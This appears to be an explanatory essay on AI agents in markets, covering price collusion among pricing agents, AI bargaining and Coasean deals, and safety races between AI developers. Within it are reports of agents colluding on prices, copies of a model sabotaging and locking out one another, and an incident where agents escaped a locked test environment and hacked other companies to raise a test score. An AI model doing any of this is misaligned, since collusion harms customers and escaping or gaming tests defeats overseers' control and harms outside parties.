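Agents that can exchange messages can agree on a common price directly instead of finding one by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximize their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

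Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence for it. Sellers with identical costs and goods would also match prices under fierce competition, at a level close to cost. The size of the markup over cost would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

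Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to similarity among the sellers. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one avoids a price war, the others probably will too. Human managers differ more, and a single aggressive seller can bring prices down.

Agreements among AI sellers can still break down, as human cartels do, when a member undercuts the agreed price. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, which benefited its customers.

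### When high prices are not collusion

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding, as Struski and colleagues warned after their LLM traders missed the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues give another example, a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, as colluding sellers would, but they held back even more when they had no memory of past choices and so couldn't have punished a rival for producing more. They had probably just failed to learn which output was most profitable.

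Something similar can happen in financial markets. Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote a study of trading bots, told Fortune that the bots learned not to trade aggressively and did well in the long run as a result. They avoided aggressive trades even when those looked more profitable, a pattern the researchers called "artificial stupidity".

Customers pay the same high price whether sellers are colluding or merely bad at pricing, but the remedy may differ. If sellers are bad at pricing, a better program can undercut them and take their customers, so competition may fix the problem. Collusion is harder to end this way. Once Calvano and colleagues' programs had settled, they earned on average only about 0.2 percent less than they would have with the best possible response to their rival, so a better program in the same position would have gained almost nothing by cutting its price.

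Investigators can test for the difference more easily with software than with people. They can force a price cut and watch the response, erase a program's memory, or rerun a market from any point. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run such tests before firms use a program, and flag any that keeps prices high by punishing rivals' cuts. But matching a rival's price cut differs only by degree from punishing it, so authorities would find it hard to decide which programs to flag.

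### What the law covers

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it doesn't prohibit high prices as such. Rivals that watch each other and independently keep their prices up generally break no law. According to Clark and Ershov, it is also legal in most jurisdictions for a firm to adopt pricing software on its own. Courts look for communication between competitors because they can rarely tell from prices alone what the competitors were thinking.

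Regulators and private plaintiffs have more evidence to use when rivals share the same software. RealPage, an American company, sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords had used the program to coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, objecting that the program used private data from competing landlords.

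In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine, but it agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents. It could still train its models on such data if the data were at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that limited price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

Some states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing programs in all industries if two or more firms use them and they draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends.

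These measures mostly target shared software and shared data. They don't fit a case where two shops each run their own agent, look only at public prices and never make an agreement. Both owners may have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not, yet agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment. The Justice Department has warned firms not to rely on their ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote a senior official who said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But requiring firms to understand their software does not ban what the software does.

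A simple warning in the instructions may not be enough. Garra found that it lowered the LLM agents' prices, but not all the way to the single-round level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay worked better and removed most of the excess. This follows a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles at, but a fixed fine does not, because it is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Adding a randomized extra competitor had the strongest effect and pushed prices below that market's equilibrium. A regulator would find it hard to copy either remedy exactly, since the first would require knowing the competitive price and the second would require keeping an artificial seller in business.

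### Whether better cooperation helps everyone

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that broad gains in cooperative skill will do more good than harm, though they recognize collusion as a danger. To cooperate on prices, a seller has to work out what its rivals want, propose terms that suit all the sellers, and keep its word. These skills are also useful in many other settings, which makes pricing a hard test of the hypothesis.

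Anthropic's experiments include a case where such skills were clearly useful. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Copies of older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 mostly either fought until one copy locked the others out or never settled the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. The agents' owners all benefit when their agents stop sabotaging each other. In the pricing game, a truce also benefits the owners, but it costs their customers money.

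The hypothesis therefore can't be right for every gain in cooperative skill. It is most plausible where everyone affected takes part in the cooperation, as on the fishers' lake, or where outsiders have some protection, as antitrust law is supposed to give buyers. How often those conditions hold is an empirical question that experiments on games chosen by researchers can't answer. The word "broad" in the hypothesis also matters, because if Ann and Ben become better at cooperating and their customers don't, the sellers gain $28 and the buyers lose $97.

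Suppose the customers also become better at cooperating. They could form a club and offer Ann and Ben $250 for 1,000 bottles. The sellers would earn as much as they did by colluding, everyone who wanted water would get it, and the buyers' gain would double from $125 to $250. But each buyer would prefer to let the others pay, and 1,000 strangers can't easily organize such a deal, while Ann and Ben only have to persuade each other. So better cooperation is likely to help small groups of sellers first, unless something also makes bargaining much easier for large groups of buyers.

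## AI agents that bargain for people: whether private deals repair what markets miss

Large groups, such as Ann and Ben's customers or the drivers on a busy road, can't easily organize deals that would benefit them all. Some economists now hope that AI agents will make these deals easy enough to be common, so that people can remove externalities themselves, without a toll or a regulator.

### Paying a neighbour to stop

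The economist Ronald Coase set out the case for private deals in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose Ben's wood fire is worth $40 a week to him, and its smoke does $60 of harm to Ann next door.

- If Ben has the right to burn wood, Ann can pay him $50 to stop. Both of them are then $10 better off.
- If Ann has the right to clean air, Ben would have to pay her at least $60 to light the fire. It isn't worth that much to him, so he doesn't.

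Ben burns no wood in either case. If the smoke did only $25 of harm, he would burn wood in both, and the law would determine only whether he had to pay Ann. This illustrates the Coase theorem, which says that if it is clear who holds the right and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the outcome with the largest total surplus, whoever holds the right.

One of Coase's examples was a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor in a consulting room next door. The doctor won in court. Coase argued that the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise, if running the machines was worth more to the confectioner than the doctor lost from the noise.

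Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, agree on terms, write a contract and check that everybody keeps to it. When a factory's smoke affects thousands of neighbours, these steps can easily cost more than the damage from the smoke.

Peyman Shahidi and colleagues revisited the argument in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, so that many more deals become worth making. They also expect new problems, such as markets congested with automated offers, and leave open whether people will be better off overall. Some firms already automate part of their bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues mention that Walmart uses software to negotiate with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that software lets a firm bargain with suppliers it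 could not afford to negotiate with individually, but any systematic error then affects all of those contracts.

### Why worthwhile deals fail

Ann and Ben find a deal easily because both know that the smoke costs her $60 and the fire is worth $40 to him. Usually, though, only Ann knows how much the smoke bothers her. If she is the one paying, she has a reason to understate it, and Ben has a reason to exaggerate how much he enjoys the fire.

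In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no bargaining scheme that makes honesty each side's best policy can complete every worthwhile trade. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) restates those conditions: the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, the ranges of possible valuations overlap, neither has to trade, and no outsider puts in money. Schemes that let people lie can't do better, because an honest scheme could reproduce their results by adjusting each report the way a liar would have.

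Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Half of all pairs have a worthwhile trade, and the possible gain averages $16.67 across all pairs. Suppose also that a scheme completes all of those trades.

1. A buyer with a value of $60 trades 60 percent of the time, because 60 percent of sellers have lower costs.
2. By claiming a value of $59, this buyer could trade 59 percent of the time on the terms meant for a $59 buyer. The good is worth a dollar more to him, so he would do 59 cents better on average than a real $59 buyer. To keep him honest, the scheme has to leave him at least that much more.
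3. The same applies to every dollar from zero upwards, so a $60 buyer must gain about $18 on average. The average over all buyers is $16.67.
4. Sellers could exaggerate their costs in the same way, so they must gain $16.67 on average too.
5. Each pair therefore needs $33.33, but the trades create only $16.67.

An outsider would have to pay the difference. Without that money, the scheme has to give up the trades with the smallest gains, which also reduces what people could get by lying. The table gives averages per pair.

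| Smallest gain that leads to a trade | Worthwhile trades completed | Gains created | Gains needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| $10 | 81% | $16.20 | $24.30 |
| $25 | 56% | $14.06 | $14.06 |
| $40 | 36% | $10.80 | $7.20 |

The best self-financing scheme completes a trade only if the gain is at least $25, a quarter of the range. This rules out 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the scheme still achieves 84 percent of the possible gains.

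Haggling can do equally well if both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer bids two-thirds of the value plus $8.33, and the seller asks two-thirds of the cost plus $25. A buyer with a value of $80 then bids $61.67 and a seller with a cost of $60 asks $65, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. Many of the game's other equilibria waste more of the possible gains.

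How much private information reduces the gains from trade depends on what people know about each other. If every buyer values the good at more than $60 and every seller's cost is below $50, a fixed price of $55 allows every trade. For cases where no fixed price does this, Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) that the best scheme always obtains at least half of the possible gains if the two sides' valuations are independent, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. Earlier work had guaranteed only 31.7 percent. But the best scheme has to fit the particular distribution of values, and actual negotiators may do much worse.

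Private information also undermines Coase's claim that it doesn't matter who holds the right. Suppose Ann's harm and Ben's enjoyment could each be anything from $0 to $100, and they use the best scheme. The smoke costs Ann $60 and the fire is worth $40 to Ben, so putting it out would gain only $20, which is too little for the scheme to produce a deal. If Ben has the right to burn wood, the fire keeps burning. If Ann has the right to clean air, there is no fire and they don't need a deal. A court that can guess which use is usually worth more can therefore do some good by giving the right to that side.

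For ordinary goods, agents have less to gain from misreporting as the number of traders grows, because each one has less influence on the price. That is one reason double auctions work so well. Pollution that affects many people is different, because they all breathe the same air whether or not they helped pay to clean it. If 1,000 neighbours share the cost of a filter, an agent can reduce its owner's share by reporting that the owner hardly minds the smoke, and the false report will almost never change whether the group buys the filter. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must agree voluntarily, the chance of completing such a deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if the deal is well worth making.

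So AI agents may remove the expense and effort of negotiating without removing the reason to hide information. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) takes a similar view of the history of trading technology, from floor traders to AI agents, arguing that impossibility results like this one persist and new technology changes only how much they cost.

### How well language models haggle

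Language models lose some gains for reasons that have little to do with hidden information. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated over packages of several issues. They reached agreement 96.2 percent of the time, after about six turns on average, and their conversations looked competent. But only 0.7 percent of the agreements were Pareto efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the total value available to the two sides.

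On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, yet the agents failed to choose it in 76.6 percent of deals. The loss was 19.5 percent when agents disclosed their preferences honestly and 21.6 percent when they did so strategically, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking at random from the packages that both sides would accept would have lost only 3.7 percentage points more than the agents did. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also reports that even its strongest agents left some gains unrealized, though in that setting the theorem gives a reason to expect this.

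Besides running auctions, Erdogan and colleagues tested how revealing hidden information affects bargaining. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price, in cases where a deal was always worthwhile. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only that some acceptable price existed and could exchange four messages, they agreed 70 percent of the time. When they knew each other's exact price limits, they agreed 93 percent of the time, but the deals became much more lopsided. On the researchers' measure of balance, the average went from the equivalent of a 70–30 split to about 94–6.

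The split then depended heavily on who went first. With exact figures and only one offer allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97 percent of the gain when they made the offer and less than 1 percent when they answered one. Longer conversations made the split more equal for several models, but not for Grok 4.7. Even with six messages, its sellers got 98.7 percent when they started and 17.4 percent when they didn't.

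Erdogan and colleagues also had agents exchange goods through a mediator that sought the largest total gain and needed both sides' consent. With exact information, the mediator's results were nearly optimal, while agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with less information. But the researchers supplied the agents' true values. In a real market, the mediator would have to ask the agents for these values, and they would again have a reason to misreport them.

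### A marketplace run by agents

Most of these experiments use invented goods, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted items and haggled on the office messaging system for a week, without checking back with anyone.

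Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one copy, which used only Opus, was real, meaning that people brought in their belongings and exchanged them. Agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants didn't know which copy was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

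People with the stronger model did better in the mixed markets:

- They completed about two more deals each.
- As sellers they got $2.68 more for the same item, and as buyers they paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.
- One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer.

The price differences moved money from some colleagues to others, so they don't show that weaker agents reduce total surplus. The extra deals might have increased that surplus, but Opus agents may have taken some of them from Haiku agents.

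The people Haiku represented don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the survey can't rule out that some of them noticed. Still, a disadvantage that shows up only when a researcher compares four copies of a market would be very hard to spot in ordinary life, where there is only one market.

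Instructions mattered less than the model. Some people asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This may not hold elsewhere. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied a lot with the person an agent represented. Anthropic's participants were also volunteers trading with coworkers, and had little reason to exploit each other.

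Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such an agent. This is some evidence that people will make deals they would otherwise not have bothered with when bargaining takes little effort.

### When the agent gets its owner wrong

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An owner gains little from an agent's bargaining skill if the agent pursues the wrong thing.

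In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood separate this kind of failure from failures between agents. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal would want. A cooperation failure occurs when agents work badly together, even if each does what its principal wants. They illustrate both with two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 points to a car and the beach road 2, but each car loses 3 points if they share the motorway and 2 if they share the beach road.

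| | Ben's car: motorway | Ben's car: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Ann's car: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, they would get 8 points between them instead of 6. If these scores match what the passengers want, the cars are perfectly faithful but fail to cooperate. Coase's remedy can fix this failure. If Ann's car gives Ben's car 2 points to take the beach road, they each end up with 4.

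Now suppose Ann would prefer the beach road, but her car doesn't know it. Under the same deal, she pays Ben to take the beach road while her own car takes her down the motorway. Making the cars better at bargaining would only make this deal more likely.

Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into problems of alignment (whether the parties want the same things) and capability (how well they pursue what they want). To measure how well an agent's aims match its principal's, they rescale both sets of payoffs so that only preferences count, then subtract half the distance between them from 1. The score is 1 if the two want the same things and 0 if they want opposite things. They measure an agent's capability by how close it comes to the best reply to what the others do. Their analysis indicates that people generally get good outcomes only when all four parts go well. It assumes that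 each person has one agent and leaves every decision to it.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests that control failures may be the larger problem in a friendly market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their owners' tastes.

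A typical agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs of books, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good after such a short chat, but it is a weak basis for trading. Suppose each agent has a 61 percent chance of judging correctly which of two books its owner prefers, the agents' mistakes are independent, and they swap only when both expect a gain. Two people who would each prefer the other's book would then swap only 37 percent of the time, and two people who would both rather keep their own books would lose them 15 percent of the time.

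A real trading floor offers more partners and chances to trade than that. Even so, Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and that they traded well with the information they had. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

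A longer interview would probably help, but telling an agent more is also risky. As Erdogan and colleagues explain, an agent whose owner hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000 needs both figures to judge when to walk away. If the seller's agent learns of the $1,000 limit, it has good reason to hold out for that much.

Agents also have to find the right trading partner. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* to simulate whole markets, because most research studies one agent or a single pair. In one experiment, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents in a restaurant market. According to Microsoft, models such as GPT-5 came close to the best possible result for customers when search was perfect, but did much worse when they had to find suitable businesses under realistic conditions. Most models also did worse when they had more choice. When the limit on search results rose from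 3 to 100, customer welfare under Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. But the hope for Coasean deals depends largely on easy search, and some of these agents did worse than a human shopper who stopped after three restaurants would have.

### People with little to offer

A voluntary deal leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without it, but this protects people only if they can manage without the deal. Suppose Ann would pay $60 to be rid of Ben's smoke if she had the money, but she has only $20 to spare. However good her agent is, she can't buy Ben out if he has the right to burn wood, though she wouldn't need to if she had the right to clean air. So who holds the right matters most to people who could never afford to buy it.

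Being in a hurry also weakens a bargainer. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which is worth less to them after every round of delay. If each round lowers its value by 1 percent for both, they split the money almost equally. If the loss is 10 percent for one of them, perhaps because the rent is due, and still 1 percent for the other, the more patient one gets more than 90 percent, whoever makes the first offer. An AI agent can save its owner time, but an owner who needs the money soon still bargains from a weaker position.

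Some people might find that nobody wants to trade with them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems each decide how much of their money to spend on their own production and how much on one another's. If Ann and an AI company spend everything on each other's products, each holds half the money in the long run. If Ann instead spent all her money on her own production while the company kept buying from her, she would end up with all of it. Buying from the company is therefore worthwhile for her only if a dollar buys at least twice as much there as it does when spent on her own production.

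If the company is so productive that Ann's work is of little use to it, it buys nothing from her. If she regularly spent money there, she would never earn it back and would eventually run out. So she buys nothing either, and gets no benefit from the company however good its products are. Cai and colleagues find equilibria of this kind in which much more powerful agents contribute nothing to weaker ones.

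The result depends on strong assumptions, including that what a dollar buys never changes. In most economies, Ann's prices would fall until somebody found her work worth buying. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo is usually credited with the standard argument that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose the company can make 100 translations or 50 drawings in an hour, and Ann can make one of either. To make a drawing, the company gives up two translations and Ann gives up only one, so both gain if she trades each drawing for one and a half translations.

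Ann is then 50 percent better off than she would be alone. But she earns one and a half translations an hour while the company makes 100, and Ricardo's argument doesn't guarantee that this will pay for food and housing. If the company also wants the land and electricity she needs, it can easily outbid her.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions designed to allocate resources fairly. Giving everyone an equally good agent would remove the kind of advantage that Opus had over Haiku. But it wouldn't do much for people who have nothing the other side wants, because the other side would lose nothing if these people's agents walked away.

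## AI developers in a race: competition over capability and safety

The companies that build AI agents are rivals, and many of their employees worry that the rivalry makes a disaster more likely. Each company gains by being first with a more powerful system, and careful testing takes time, so each has a reason to test less, even though none gains from losing control of its system or helping a terrorist build a weapon. Most of the harm in a disaster would fall on people outside the companies, so the risk is also an externality.

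### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the problem to a simple game:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
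- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Ann and Ben lead the only two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and can expect 0.5. But that isn't an equilibrium, and neither is a safety level of 0.8:

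1. If Ann lowers her safety from 0.8 to 0.79, her chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent.
2. Winning is worth about 0.8 to her, so the better chance gains her 0.008.
3. She would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. That loses her 0.005.
4. She comes out ahead, so she makes the cut. Ben reasons in the same way.

The gain and the loss from cutting safety balance only when both teams have lowered their safety levels to 0.5. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams do worse than they could. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is the smaller of *µ*/(*en*) and 1.

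### More teams, more hostility and more information

The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

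More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. A team in a five-way race wins a fifth of the time, but a small cut in safety improves its chances by as much as it would in a two-way race. Hostility between teams also adds to the danger, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to overtake it.

The risk also depends on what teams know about each other. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. If they know everyone's capability, the risk depends on how far the leader is ahead. Suppose Ann leads Ben by 0.2 and *e* is 1. If she chose a safety level of 0.5, Ben could drop to just under 0.3 and win, which he would prefer to losing. Ann has to lower her level to 0.2 before he has nothing to gain by overtaking her. With a smaller lead she would have to go lower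 still, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

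The values of *µ* and *e* are invented, so these percentages are not forecasts. The game also has only one winner, and precautions never help sell the product, though some real customers will pay for a system that behaves reliably. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster hurts every team equally. The game leaves out people who belong to no team, so the equilibrium is worse for the world than the teams' payoffs suggest.

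### The 2026 proposals to set a common pace

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

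The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its training because of the incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language.

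Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September and proposed a law in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or start using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
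- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government would hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

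Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety without a law. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they happen without anyone directing them.

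The comparison is fair up to a point, because employees and customers can reward precautions they can see and care about. But they don't bear most of the risk, so the precautions they reward may fall well short of what would be best for everyone else. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he doesn't rely on recruits alone to stop it.

### What one company's restraint can do

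Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

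The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, included the delay and two kinds of waiting period in its model of AI progress. One is the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, and the other is the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
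| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay sets Anthropic back by two or three days, largely because its researchers keep working in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model, and each delayed model then starts contributing to its successor later. The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

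According to this estimate, one late training run does little to change when capabilities arrive. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, which the estimate doesn't cover, so the delay may still have been useful. Whether restraint by one company is futile in general also depends on how rivals respond.

In the race between Ann and Ben, their response can matter a lot. Suppose *µ* and *e* are 1, nobody knows any capabilities, and Ann binds herself to complete safety. If Ben stays at 0.5, she wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. But Ben no longer has to be so reckless to beat her. His best choice is now about 0.82, which wins him two-thirds of the races. The risk falls to 12 percent, and Ann can expect 0.33, more than the 0.25 she had before. (Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't commit themselves in advance, so this result is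 an extension of their model.)

Ann gains only if Ben can see her commitment and believes it will last. She also gains much less when there are more competitors. If she were one of five, the other four would still race each other, and four such teams have a 75 percent chance of disaster even without her.

There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other on safety. When Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But letting in evaluators slows a company far less than delaying a model does, so this is weak evidence that rivals would also match a real slowdown.

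Evaluators could still make later commitments more believable by confirming that a company takes the precautions it announces. In the model, the potentially harmful information is about capabilities, so evaluators would ideally report on precautions without revealing how close the race is.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Ann and Ben could solve their problem if each promised full safety on condition that the other did the same. Between competing companies, such a promise may break the law. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages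 and an injunction under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

The plaintiffs, who have no leaked documents, argue that the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman had answered that OpenAI needn't wait for one. Asking for legal permission to cooperate can create evidence against a company, since the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They cite Altman's answer as proof of intent.

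Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. On this view, a company may legally slow down and lose ground, but it may not agree to slow down on condition that its rivals do too. Companies could perhaps announce precautions separately and copy one another, much as sellers may legally match each other's prices, but the plaintiffs treat a public exchange of that kind as the illegal agreement.

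The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the problem to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. Their reasons differed:

- One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
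- Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a Supreme Court case about engineers. (In 1978, the court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.)
- A third thought AI companies had already shown that they wouldn't protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance.
- At least one was open to an exemption, because any explicit coordination without one would risk a slippery slope.

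The Chamber is a business lobby and gives no count of the answers, so they are a sample of arguments and not a poll of the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Regulation would avoid the legal problem, since companies that obey the same law don't have to agree on anything. But President Trump has rejected calls for it. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but an exemption has powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

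### What competition gives the public, and who would gain from less of it

Competition benefits subscribers because rivals have to keep improving their models and can't charge whatever they like. A slowdown would postpone whatever good the next model would do, and Amodei himself expects AI to bring enormous benefits for medicine and science. Competition also gives more people access through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading models. This helps people who can't pay for the best models, but it also puts the technology beyond the control of any one company or government.

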